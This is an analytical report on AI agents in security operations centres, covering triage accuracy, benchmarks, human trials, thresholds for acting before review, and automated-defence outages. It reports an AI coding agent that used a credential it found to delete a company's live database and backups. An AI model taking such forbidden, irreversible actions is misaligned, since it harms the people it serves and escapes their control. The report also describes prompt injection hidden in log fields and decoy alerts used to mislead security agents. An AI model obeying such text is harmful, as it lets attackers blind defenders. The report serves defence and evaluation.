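In Omdia's survey of 400 professionals, 56% expected a fully autonomous SOC within three years. This is a forecast, so it shouldn't be added to figures for current use. The result also depends on how respondents understood "fully autonomous", which could mean L4 or L5 on Shuja's scale.

Splunk's own description of the results is more restrained. The page offering the report opens with a quotation that calls collaboration between machines and people "still the future for now". Splunk says in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* that human oversight remains essential as AI takes over more of the work. A "Trusted Autonomous SOC" in this sense still includes people, so Gartner's prediction that there will never be an autonomous SOC may be compatible with most of what Splunk hopes to sell.

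### Products that contain attacks by themselves

Software contained attacks without human approval long before AI agents existed. Antivirus programs have quarantined suspicious files for decades, and many endpoint detection and response (EDR) products can automatically disconnect an infected computer from the network. Few people think of quarantining a file as an AI decision, so surveys about AI probably miss much of this automation.

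Newer products do the same with accounts. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from email, accounts and computers. When these signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is in progress, the feature can disable a user's account or isolate a device without waiting for anyone. Analysts can undo the action, and customers can exempt particular accounts. That puts a person on the loop, as with an agent at L3 on the action matrix.

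Managed detection and response providers, such as Blackpoint, contain identity attacks for their customers, in which the intruder uses someone's account, as in the clerk's case. If the provider disables the account at 2:12 a.m. and the customer finds out at breakfast, nobody at the customer approved the action, but an analyst on the provider's night shift may have. If one did, the provider would call the response human in the loop, though the customer would still call it automatic. A survey of customers alone therefore can't distinguish responses that an analyst approved from those that ran without a person.

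This ambiguity could affect many answers, because 85% of Darktrace's respondents said they preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. To compare such services, a buyer needs to know the share of containment actions that the software took before anyone at the provider or the customer approved them. A fast average response time is not enough, because a well-staffed night shift can also respond quickly.

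### Why AI examines more than it acts on

The evidence suggests that coverage is close to complete in the most advanced teams, while unattended action is uncommon and mostly limited to narrow cases. The difference has more to do with the consequences of a mistake than with what AI can do. An agent that can investigate a login can also issue the one command needed to disable an account. But wrongly disabling an account keeps someone from working, while examining an alert unnecessarily only wastes a little computing time.

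Investigating and acting also need different preparation. To let an agent investigate, a team mainly has to give it permission to read logs and documents. To let it act, the team has to give it credentials that an attacker could misuse, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and make sure somebody can reverse them. The team should also know how often the agent is wrong. Anthropic's team designed and implemented CLUE within a week, but months later it was still working out how to measure accuracy.

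High coverage shortens the response because the evidence is ready when a person arrives. But in the 70% of Darktrace's respondents' SOCs where AI acts only with approval, the action still has to wait for a person. How much that wait matters depends on how approval works, and the survey answer "with human approval" covers very different arrangements. In the earlier example, the analyst on shift approved the action before the intruder spread, while the manager's approval came too late, but both organisations would have given that same answer.

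## How often are AI agents wrong about alerts and incidents?

Teams hesitate to let agents act alone partly because agents produce false positives and miss attacks. The trouble each error causes depends on how rare attacks are among the alerts.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a large organisation gets 10,000 alerts a day, and 10 of them come from real attacks. Its agent catches 95% of attacks and clears 99% of harmless alerts. On an average day, the results look like this.

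| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Agent closes | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the alerts the agent flags are real attacks. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces about ten false alarms for every attack. The agent also misses one attack every two days, or about 180 a year.

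Bayes' theorem gives the share of flagged alerts that are real, known as precision:

Precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all alerts that are attacks), *c* is the share of attacks the agent catches, and *f* is the share of harmless alerts it wrongly flags. With *b* = 0.001, *c* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, precision (the share of flagged alerts that are attacks) is 8.7%. Expecting nearly every flagged alert to be real because the agent correctly clears 99% of harmless ones is the base-rate fallacy.

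Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to software that searches logs for intruders. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

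An agent that triages alerts has an easier task because detection rules have already filtered out most harmless activity. Even with low precision, the agent helps analysts, who find an attack in about one of every 12 alerts it flags, instead of one in 1,000 without it. But if the agent isolated a computer for every alert it flagged, about 100 of its 109 isolations a day would be mistakes.

Reducing one type of error may not reduce the other. If the agent caught every attack, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. If it cleared 99.9% of harmless alerts instead of 99%, its precision would rise to 49%, but it would still miss 180 attacks a year.

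### Why overall accuracy is uninformative

The agent in the example gives the right verdict on 99.0% of all alerts, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right on 99.9%. Overall accuracy counts every error equally, and nearly all the alerts are harmless, so it mostly measures how rarely the agent raises a false alarm.

Random audits don't easily reveal missed attacks either. Only about one in 20,000 closed alerts is an attack, so analysts who re-examined 350 random closures would almost certainly find none. That result would still be statistically compatible with misses in up to about 0.9% of closures, or 85 missed attacks a day. A team can learn more by running simulated attacks and counting how many the agent catches, much as researchers do in controlled tests.

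### Tests of triage

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 of the alerts generated by replaying four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. Of these, 225 came from attacks. For each alert, the agent searched the SIEM for evidence, then closed or escalated the alert. The study compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest method, which allowed at most three searches before a verdict, had the best overall score. It judged roughly 93% of all alerts correctly but missed 40% of the attacks, while the worst method missed 70%.

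The same researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One investigates and proposes a verdict, a critic challenges it without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Also using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and wrongly flagged about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (1.2%). On a smaller set of alerts, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 in this design, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of attacks. The miss rate therefore depends on both the model and the design, and a team that changes either has to test again.

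AIDA's average of 3.1% also obscures how often it missed the rarer attacks. Two kinds of web scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed only three of those. It missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights. These are the attacks a security team would least want to miss, though five alerts are too few to establish a rate.

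In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on cloud incidents. The company took 129 patterns from its incident records and replayed variations of them in test accounts, producing 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, though the separate figures for each type of attack imply about 69%. The company estimates that its Tier 2 analysts catch 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms, but that estimate comes from everyday operations, not from the same cases.

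Both tests contained far more attacks than an ordinary alert queue does. The table shows what would happen if the two systems kept the same error rates at the large organisation, where one alert in 1,000 is an attack.

| System | Attacks in the test | Precision in the test | False alarms per day at the organisation | Precision at the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 18% | 95% | About 120 | 8% |
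| AWS agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 60% | 84% | About 2,700 | 0.4% |

The AWS agent would probably do better than this in practice, because the researchers designed the false alarms to look suspicious and many everyday alerts are easier to dismiss. But precision measured in a test or at another company doesn't carry over to a queue with a different share of attacks, and neither does the 7% false-positive rate that Anthropic reports for CLUE.

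Other models raise too many false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on operating-system logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. Several models were good at spotting data theft. On the other tasks, which included judging alerts and tracing an intruder's movement between machines, the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual file names and bursts of activity were enough to trigger these errors. Larger models weren't always better, and a prompt change that helped one model could make another worse.

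GPT-4.1 closed too many alerts in one study, while these models flagged too many in another. The difference may come partly from the set-up. Anand and colleagues gave the models the relevant logs, whereas the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested had to search for them and often found none.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 135 alerts and 25 incidents of the kind used to train junior analysts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, did much better than earlier models, especially on the harder investigations, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

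### Tests of investigation

Once an agent has decided that an alert is serious, it has to work out what the intruder did. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. In each of 589 questions, the agent starts from one alert and has to find a fact several steps away, such as the identifier of an account involved later in the attack. A correct answer scores 1. An agent that answers wrongly can still score 0.4 for finding the step just before the answer, and less for earlier steps.

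GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.293 on average. In the study's 2026 update, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. Both models date from November 2025, so the best score roughly doubled in a year and a half. Because the scores include partial credit, 0.606 doesn't mean Claude Opus 4.5 answered 61% of the questions correctly.

The agents relied heavily on alerts that detection rules had already raised. With the same settings, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the alert records, leaving only raw logs, and rose to 0.459 when they kept the alerts and removed the raw logs. They had built the questions from the alert records, which explains part of the gap. Still, an agent is likely to do worse against an intruder who has avoided the detection rules.

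Some widely quoted low scores are out of date. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and CrowdStrike, tested models with multiple-choice questions on malware and on reports about attackers. The models, all older than GPT-5 and Claude 4, correctly answered 23 to 34% of the malware questions and 43 to 53% of the report questions. The scoring was also strict, since a question could have several right options and a model got credit only if it picked all of them and no others. Random guessing would have scored under 1% on malware and under 2% on reports.

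The newest results come from the security company Legion Security. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) inserted attacks from 74 templates into simulated companies, the smaller of which had over 300 employees and 600,000 logged events. They ran GPT-5.5 in five agent designs. Its reports contained 91 to 96% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach, and 82 to 88% of the network addresses, domains and other indicators that belonged to the attack. But 28 to 39% of the indicators listed in the reports were not part of the attack.

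Newer or competing models had the same problem in smaller runs. Depending on the design, 67% to 75% of the indicators GPT-5.6 Terra reported were correct, compared with 40% to 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85% in one design, but its reports there contained only 37% of the expected conclusions.

The agents did worst when no single event looked alarming. In invoice fraud that unfolded over weeks of plausible emails, they reached 38 to 75% of the expected conclusions. When an employee copied large numbers of files before resigning, they reached 52 to 72%. The employee was authorized to open those files, so the only clue was the quantity. Every case in this test contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the same agents would make a convincing case that a harmless alert was an attack.

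### Unnecessary containment

An agent can identify the attacker correctly and still shut down the wrong machine. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this in a simulation where an intruder sends a phishing email, steals credentials, spreads and tries to take data. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains and reset users. Barnes ran four models, all from the second half of 2025, through 40 episodes each and counted the actions they took, regardless of what they wrote in their reports.

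| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share wrong when the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

These are percentages of episodes, so an episode counts even if only one of several actions was wrong. The models took a little over 0.4 wrong actions for every correct one, so roughly 30% of their containment actions were wrong. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat, and their mistake was to contain other things as well.

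Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and made mistakes in fewer episodes. But the last column suggests that Claude's mistakes were spread over fewer episodes because it acted in fewer. It contained nothing in 15 of the 40 episodes, although each involved a real attack, and when it did act, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2.

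Across the four models, only 38 to 54% of containment actions came after the model had looked at trustworthy evidence about the target. The prompt may have encouraged the models to act before checking, since it listed every containment tool and gave examples of how to use them. A team could use software to require this check before any containment action, which would probably lower the error rate, but Barnes did not test that.

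### Trials with human analysts

Comparing an agent with people requires giving both the same cases. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

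The analysts in the control group caught 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they called malicious actually were. They were judging emails from outside their own work and had a financial incentive to work quickly, so they may be more accurate in their regular jobs. Even so, human verdicts are an unreliable standard for judging an agent.

Microsoft's product closes emails that it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Under this arrangement, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the ratio fell to 3.1. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had closed, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

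The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the trial's original 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails. At that rate, it would close one in five malicious emails without an analyst seeing them.

To find out how analysts react to mistakes, Bono gave some malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono concludes that it isn't worth having people recheck the emails an agent has cleared. But a team that follows this advice would also miss the 54% that analysts caught despite the false verdict.

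A smaller study, *ContextBuddy* (2025), found similarly mixed results for an assistant that suggests which background information an analyst should look at. Non-experts who used it classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time, but in a few cases they accepted its suggestion and made a worse decision.

### eSentire's 95%

The best-known figure from live operations comes from eSentire, a company that monitors and defends other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's customer story *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, eSentire compared Claude's decisions with those of its most senior analysts in 1,000 real investigations and found 95% agreement. The story mentions Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4, so a current model might do better.

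A thousand real investigations is a good sample, and chance alone would shift the result by only one or two percentage points. But it is unclear what the 95% measures, because Anthropic calls it both "alignment" with the analysts and "validation accuracy", and these differ when the analysts are wrong. Suppose each case has two possible verdicts, the analysts are right 94% of the time, and Claude agrees with them 95% of the time. Claude's accuracy could then be anywhere from 89%, if it disagreed only when the analysts were right, to 99%, if it disagreed only when they were wrong.

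Experts don't always agree with one another either. In the AWS study, security engineers who labelled the same cases agreed on 94.2% of triage verdicts. The cases differed from eSentire's, but this suggests that 95% may be close to the highest agreement to expect. Agreement rates also can't show whether an agent has become better than the analysts, because the agent scores lower whenever it correctly disagrees with them.

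The meaning of the 95% agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. If the analysts considered 950 of the 1,000 investigations harmless, a program that called everything harmless would also have agreed with them 95% of the time, while missing every case they considered a threat. Anthropic gives no breakdown by severity and does not say how many of the roughly 50 disagreements were attacks that Claude had dismissed.

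Anthropic also doesn't say whether the analysts reached their verdicts before they saw Claude's. The order can make a large difference, as the false verdicts in Microsoft's trial showed. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, warns that the analysts using it were influenced by its reasoning and so could not independently judge its accuracy. They also chose which alerts to bring to it, so its accuracy on those alerts may not apply to the rest of the queue.

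eSentire could settle much of this with the records it already has. It could publish the disagreements by severity and direction, have analysts who never saw Claude's answers repeat a sample, and check which of the closed cases later turned out to be intrusions.

### How one error leads to another

Each step in an investigation depends on the steps before it. If an agent assumes at the start that the payroll clerk is travelling, it may look for a hotel booking and never check whether someone has set her mailbox to forward messages. Amouyal and colleagues write that early missteps like this silently determine where an agent searches next. The final report can then support a wrong conclusion with many accurate details.

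AI agents' errors often start with missing evidence. Tsegai and colleagues studied an agent using a widely used method in which each result guides the next search. It dismissed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine, or that the logs never reached the SIEM. None of the five methods in the study included a check to tell these possibilities apart.

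More searching didn't reliably help, because agents that kept looking often collected more empty results and became more confident that the alert was harmless. Four of the five methods also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may review a closed alert.

Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. When it reviewed its draft verdicts, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Most of these changes came from reinterpreting evidence it already had. When it instead wrote and answered a list of checking questions, it corrected 25 errors but introduced 132.

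A majority vote among three separate investigations by the same model still missed 54% of attacks. Voting helps most when errors are independent, but all five methods missed the same attack 26 times in 225, compared with about 9 times if their errors had been independent.

The methods still differed enough for their disagreements to be informative. A team that escalated every alert flagged by at least one method would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, missing only 12%. It would also have escalated 14% of harmless alerts, or about 1,400 a day at the large organisation. Anthropic's experiment with parallel CLUE investigations involves the same trade-off between missed attacks and extra work.

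AIDA's separate judge did much better than self-review, but only at correcting false alarms. With GPT-4.1, it overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms. It never overturned the investigating agent's dismissal of a real attack. The improvement in catching attacks must therefore have come mainly from the investigation itself, where AIDA instructs the agent to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence.

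When Tsegai and colleagues tried AIDA on another recorded attack, it missed one alert out of about 20. The investigating agent had searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found nothing but the original alert. The critic and the judge reviewed the same limited evidence and agreed with the investigating agent. A checker that can run its own searches, or a person who knows which logs should exist, is more likely to notice that evidence is missing.

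### Deliberate deception

Attackers can cause these errors by hiding instructions (prompt injection) in emails or in log fields that outsiders can fill in, such as the username in a failed login.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text led a model to play down an attack. They added four types of hostile text to artificial logs and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify events, summarise them or recommend a response. The table shows the attacker's average success rate.

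| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Marking log contents as untrusted data, separate from instructions | 17.3% |
| The same marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% |
| The same marking, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% |

The averages understate the danger because they include types of text that almost never worked, while an attacker would choose one that worked. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and the most effective text distorted 96% of them without any defence and 38% with a fixed set of answers. A stricter defence was not always better. One type of text misled the model about 15% of malicious events when the contents were marked as untrusted, but 33% when the answers were also restricted.

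Newer models resist the crudest attempts to manipulate them with hostile text but remain vulnerable to others. In the OpenSec simulation, Barnes counted how often a model acted on a target that appeared only in the hostile text. Obvious instructions succeeded in 0 to 7% of episodes, depending on the model, and text that fitted the investigation succeeded in 15 to 25%. The models could isolate machines and block domains, so the hostile text affected their actions as well as their written output.

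An attacker can also hide a real intrusion among decoy alerts. Although an AI agent doesn't suffer from alert fatigue, decoys can still tire the analysts who receive its escalations. If an attacker triggers 10,000 extra alerts and the agent wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts have another 100 cases to read. In the closest test of this, Amouyal and colleagues tripled the innocent activity that resembled an attack. GPT-5.5's results worsened only slightly. The share of real indicators it found fell from 88% to 87%, and the share of its reported indicators that were correct fell from 69% to 67%. However, that activity was random, and an attacker who knew how the agent tends to behave could choose decoys more carefully.

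An attacker may instead want the agent to respond, and could make a healthy server or an innocent employee look compromised so that the defender's own software shuts them out. None of these tests measured how often such staged activity succeeds without hostile text. But agents that already contain innocent systems in most of the episodes where they act are probably easy to fool this way.

Read-only access is the most dependable protection against this. An agent that can search logs but not disable accounts can't lock anyone out, whatever it reads. If the agent has permission to act, the team can require confirmation from a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the company's staff records, and enforce this with ordinary software. Similarly, the security rules that Kolluri and colleagues tested require the agent to ask before taking a consequential action based on text an outsider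 could have written.

Limiting an agent to read-only access does not prevent missed attacks, because the agent can still call an intrusion harmless. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the specific log fields that support a harmless verdict, and allowing it to recommend inaction only if software can check that evidence. For the payroll clerk, a travel booking in the company's own system could justify closing the alert, but a note in the login record saying that the trip was approved could not, since the person who logged in may have written it.

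## When is it worth acting before a person has checked?

An agent that makes mistakes can still be right to act at once if waiting for a person would do more harm on average than its mistakes do. Decision theory gives a simple threshold based on the harm from a delay and the harm from a wrong action.

### A threshold for acting at once

Suppose an agent suspects an attack and can either contain it now or ask an analyst first. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the extra loss if containment waits for the analyst, and *C* the loss from a wrong action.

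| | Attack is real | Alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | *C* |
| Wait for the analyst | *L* | 0 |

The table leaves out any harm that would be the same whether the system acts immediately or waits for an analyst. If the attack is real, for example, the analyst would order the same containment a little later, so the disruption from containment would appear in both rows.

Acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and waiting costs *pL*. Acting is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

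*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work and help-desk time, while waiting lets a real intruder do another $50,000 of damage. The agent should isolate the laptop if the chance of an attack is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. Now suppose that wrongly shutting down a production database that takes customers' orders costs $200,000. With the same $50,000 loss from waiting, the threshold is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%.

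The threshold for isolating a laptop is so low that acting first can be worthwhile even when the agent is usually wrong. At the large organisation in the earlier base-rate example, only 9% of the alerts that the agent flags are real attacks. If it isolated a laptop for every one, its 100 or so mistakes would cost $50,000 a day, but the 9.5 timely isolations would save $475,000. Few organisations would tolerate a hundred needless isolations a day, though, and a good agent would use the evidence in each alert to distinguish those with a 30% chance of being real attacks from those with a 0.3% chance.

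*L* is the cost of the delay, not of the whole attack. If an analyst on shift can decide in five minutes, before the intruder reaches other machines, *L* might be only $2,000, and the laptop threshold rises to 20%. A night shift can therefore partly replace unattended action. If an intruder has already been inside for a year, waiting another hour may cost almost nothing.

The formula also implies that a team requiring 90% certainty before an agent isolates a laptop treats a wrong isolation as nine times as bad as the delay. The managed provider Blackpoint lets an AI agent contain only "high-confidence threats" without a person. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026) gives the company's speed figures, an average of less than two minutes and a best of 21 seconds, but no confidence threshold or error rate. A high threshold may make sense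 for a provider that cannot know how much harm locking each account would do to its customer.

### When the assumptions fail

The threshold is only correct if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, the analyst is always right and errors are independent of one another.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results, so that nine in ten of the alerts it rates at 90% are attacks. If only 60% of those alerts are attacks, shutting down the database costs $80,000 on average and waiting costs $30,000, so the agent loses an average of $50,000 each time it acts instead of waiting. The same overconfidence doesn't change the laptop decision, because 60% is still far above the 1% threshold. That decision would be wrong if the agent estimated 2% and the true figure were 0.2%.

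Probabilities learned from a test, like precision measured in one, are too high for live use, where attacks are much rarer. If half the test alerts were attacks, a reported probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or about 0.9%, which is too low to justify acting before a check, even for the laptop.

Waiting for an analyst is less attractive when the analyst can make mistakes. Suppose the analyst dismisses 20% of real attacks and approves 10% of needless shutdowns, and an attack costs $50,000 if the analyst contains it and $500,000 if nobody does. Waiting then costs $140,000 on average when the attack is real and $20,000 when it is not. The database threshold drops from 80% to 56%.

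But this assumes that a correct shutdown stays in place. If the same analyst reviews it afterwards and wrongly restarts the database in 20% of real attacks, the threshold goes back up to about 82%.

Errors are independent when one wrong action does not make another more likely. An agent that isolates 1,000 laptops a year and is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 mistakes. If the errors are independent, they happen about once a week and cost $25,000 in total. If a faulty detection rule causes all 50 on one morning and the laptops belong to a call centre, nobody answers the phones and the cost is much higher. A threshold calculated for one laptop would still permit all 50 isolations.

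### Incidents caused by automated defence

The best-documented failures of automated defence are of this last kind, in which one fault affects many systems at once.

#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent it a new file of patterns for recognising attacks. One pattern required Falcon to check 21 pieces of data, but Falcon's own code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

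About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, disrupting hospitals, airlines and other organisations, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the crash.

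AI did not cause this failure. Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them, and its engineers write such patterns themselves. A person who read the file before release might well have missed the error. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the missing data had never mattered, and CrowdStrike trusted its automatic validator and a run of successful releases. Installing the file on a few ordinary Windows computers would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

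#### Microsoft Entra, April 2025

Entra ID, Microsoft's service for signing in to company accounts, once locked people out after Microsoft accidentally generated alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft's explanation involves no AI. On 18 April 2025 the company discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have recorded only information about them. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which set off the alerts.

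Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand report by an administrator who could not sign in on the Saturday morning and regained access by resetting his password. His audit log records the event on 19 April, while Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to 20 April. The statement does not include how many accounts were locked or when everyone regained access.

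A check by each customer might not have helped much. One customer, who saw only one affected account in his organisation, suspected a false alarm but changed the password anyway to be safe. A review at Microsoft before the alerts took effect would have had a much better chance of preventing the lockouts, because someone there could have seen that alerts were appearing at many organisations just after the company had cancelled the tokens.

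#### Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026

Railway runs websites and databases for about three million users, partly on computers it rents from Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's main account, along with many others. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* reports that Google was responding to a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining. Google had given no public explanation, and nothing published shows whether AI chose the accounts.

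*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) records the suspension at 22:20 UTC and the return of account access at 22:29, but also lists failures from 22:10. The outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, computers and network connections each had to be recovered separately. Railway's systems at other providers kept running, but they relied on Google Cloud for the routing information that directed traffic to customers' sites. When their stored copies of that information expired, the sites became unreachable. GitHub, which many Railway users need to log in, then began limiting the large number of repeated requests.

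A human check would very probably have helped before Google Cloud suspended Railway's account. TechRadar says Railway spends at least $10 million a year with Google Cloud, so a reviewer would have had good reason to call first. Railway says it got no warning, but TechRadar was told that Google had warned affected users. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway now plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup, so the mistake hurt Google too.

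### Cases that did involve AI

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI security agent causing a large outage at the organisation it was defending. This is weak evidence of safety, because few organisations let AI act alone, a single wrongly isolated laptop doesn't make the news, and companies have little reason to publish such mistakes. In the OpenSec simulation, models took containment action against something innocent in most of the episodes where they acted.

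The closest real case involves a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. In 2026 the car-rental software firm PocketOS had it working in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential problem, found another credential and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups stored beside it. This took nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data. A confirmation request would probably have prevented the deletion, because the agent had guessed that its command would affect only the test environment.

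AI played a more indirect part when the US National Security Agency's internal network failed in November 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, that researchers had found using AI. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) quotes him as saying that upgraded systems were "not coming back as expected". The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reports that the agency told most staff to stay away. There is no sign that an AI agent installed the patches, and the work took place during planned maintenance, so people presumably had a chance to check it. But when AI finds flaws faster, waiting to patch becomes more dangerous, which encourages organisations to accept more risk when they patch.

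### Milder and temporary actions

A team can make unattended action safer by improving the agent or by limiting the harm a mistake can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause, or "blast radius". Anthropic says better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius keeps growing as agents get more access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would not have considered a year earlier.

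Often the simplest way to lower *C* is to choose a milder action. Instead of shutting down the database, the agent could block the one account behaving suspiciously. Suppose a wrong block costs $500 and a correct one prevents 60% of the $50,000 loss. If *e* is the share of the loss that an action prevents, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *eL*), or 1.6% here.

Having a milder option also raises the probability needed to justify the drastic one. At a probability of 85%, shutting down the database is better than waiting, but blocking the account is better still. The shutdown becomes the best choice only above about 91%. A team that compares each action only with waiting will therefore shut down the database too often.

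Time limits reduce *C* when a mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose the agent disables the payroll clerk's account at 2:11 a.m. and the block expires after an hour. If the agent was wrong, the clerk can log in as usual in the morning, but if it was right and nobody has looked by 3:11, the intruder can get back in. The limit should therefore be comfortably longer than the time the on-call analyst needs (20 minutes in the earlier example), and the agent should page the analyst when it acts.

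An undo function helps only if it works on the route the agent uses. Customers who deleted something through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately, and PocketOS's agent used that route. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the company has since extended the 48-hour period to those commands.

Recovering from an action can also take much longer than undoing it, as Google's nine-minute suspension showed, so *C* should include the whole recovery. Because a system may not restart by itself, a security team can measure recovery by isolating and reconnecting a test copy of each important system.

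### Caps on actions

Time limits and milder actions reduce the harm from each mistake, but the main protection against many mistakes at once is a cap on how many actions an agent can take without approval. Suppose the cap is five laptop isolations an hour, each isolation costs $500, and a faulty rule suddenly flags 2,000 laptops. Isolating them all would cost at least $1 million. The cap limits the cost in the first hour to $2,500 and keeps the other 1,995 laptops working while someone investigates.

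The cap deliberately restores a human limit on the rate of isolations. The agent carries out the first five in an hour at its own speed, and any more wait for a person. This rarely causes delays in normal hours. If the agent needs an average of two isolations an hour, at random times, it will need more than five in only about one hour in 60. When it does reach the cap, either an attack is unusually large or something is wrong with the agent, and a person should look in both cases.

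However, the cap slows the response most when an attack is spreading fastest. If ransomware reaches 200 laptops within minutes, the agent isolates five and asks for approval to isolate the other 195. A manager who approves 12 requests an hour would need more than 16 hours to get through them. The team can avoid this by letting the person on duty lift the cap for the whole incident with one decision. It should also page that person as soon as the agent reaches the cap, because an attacker might use up the cap by triggering five needless isolations before starting the real attack.

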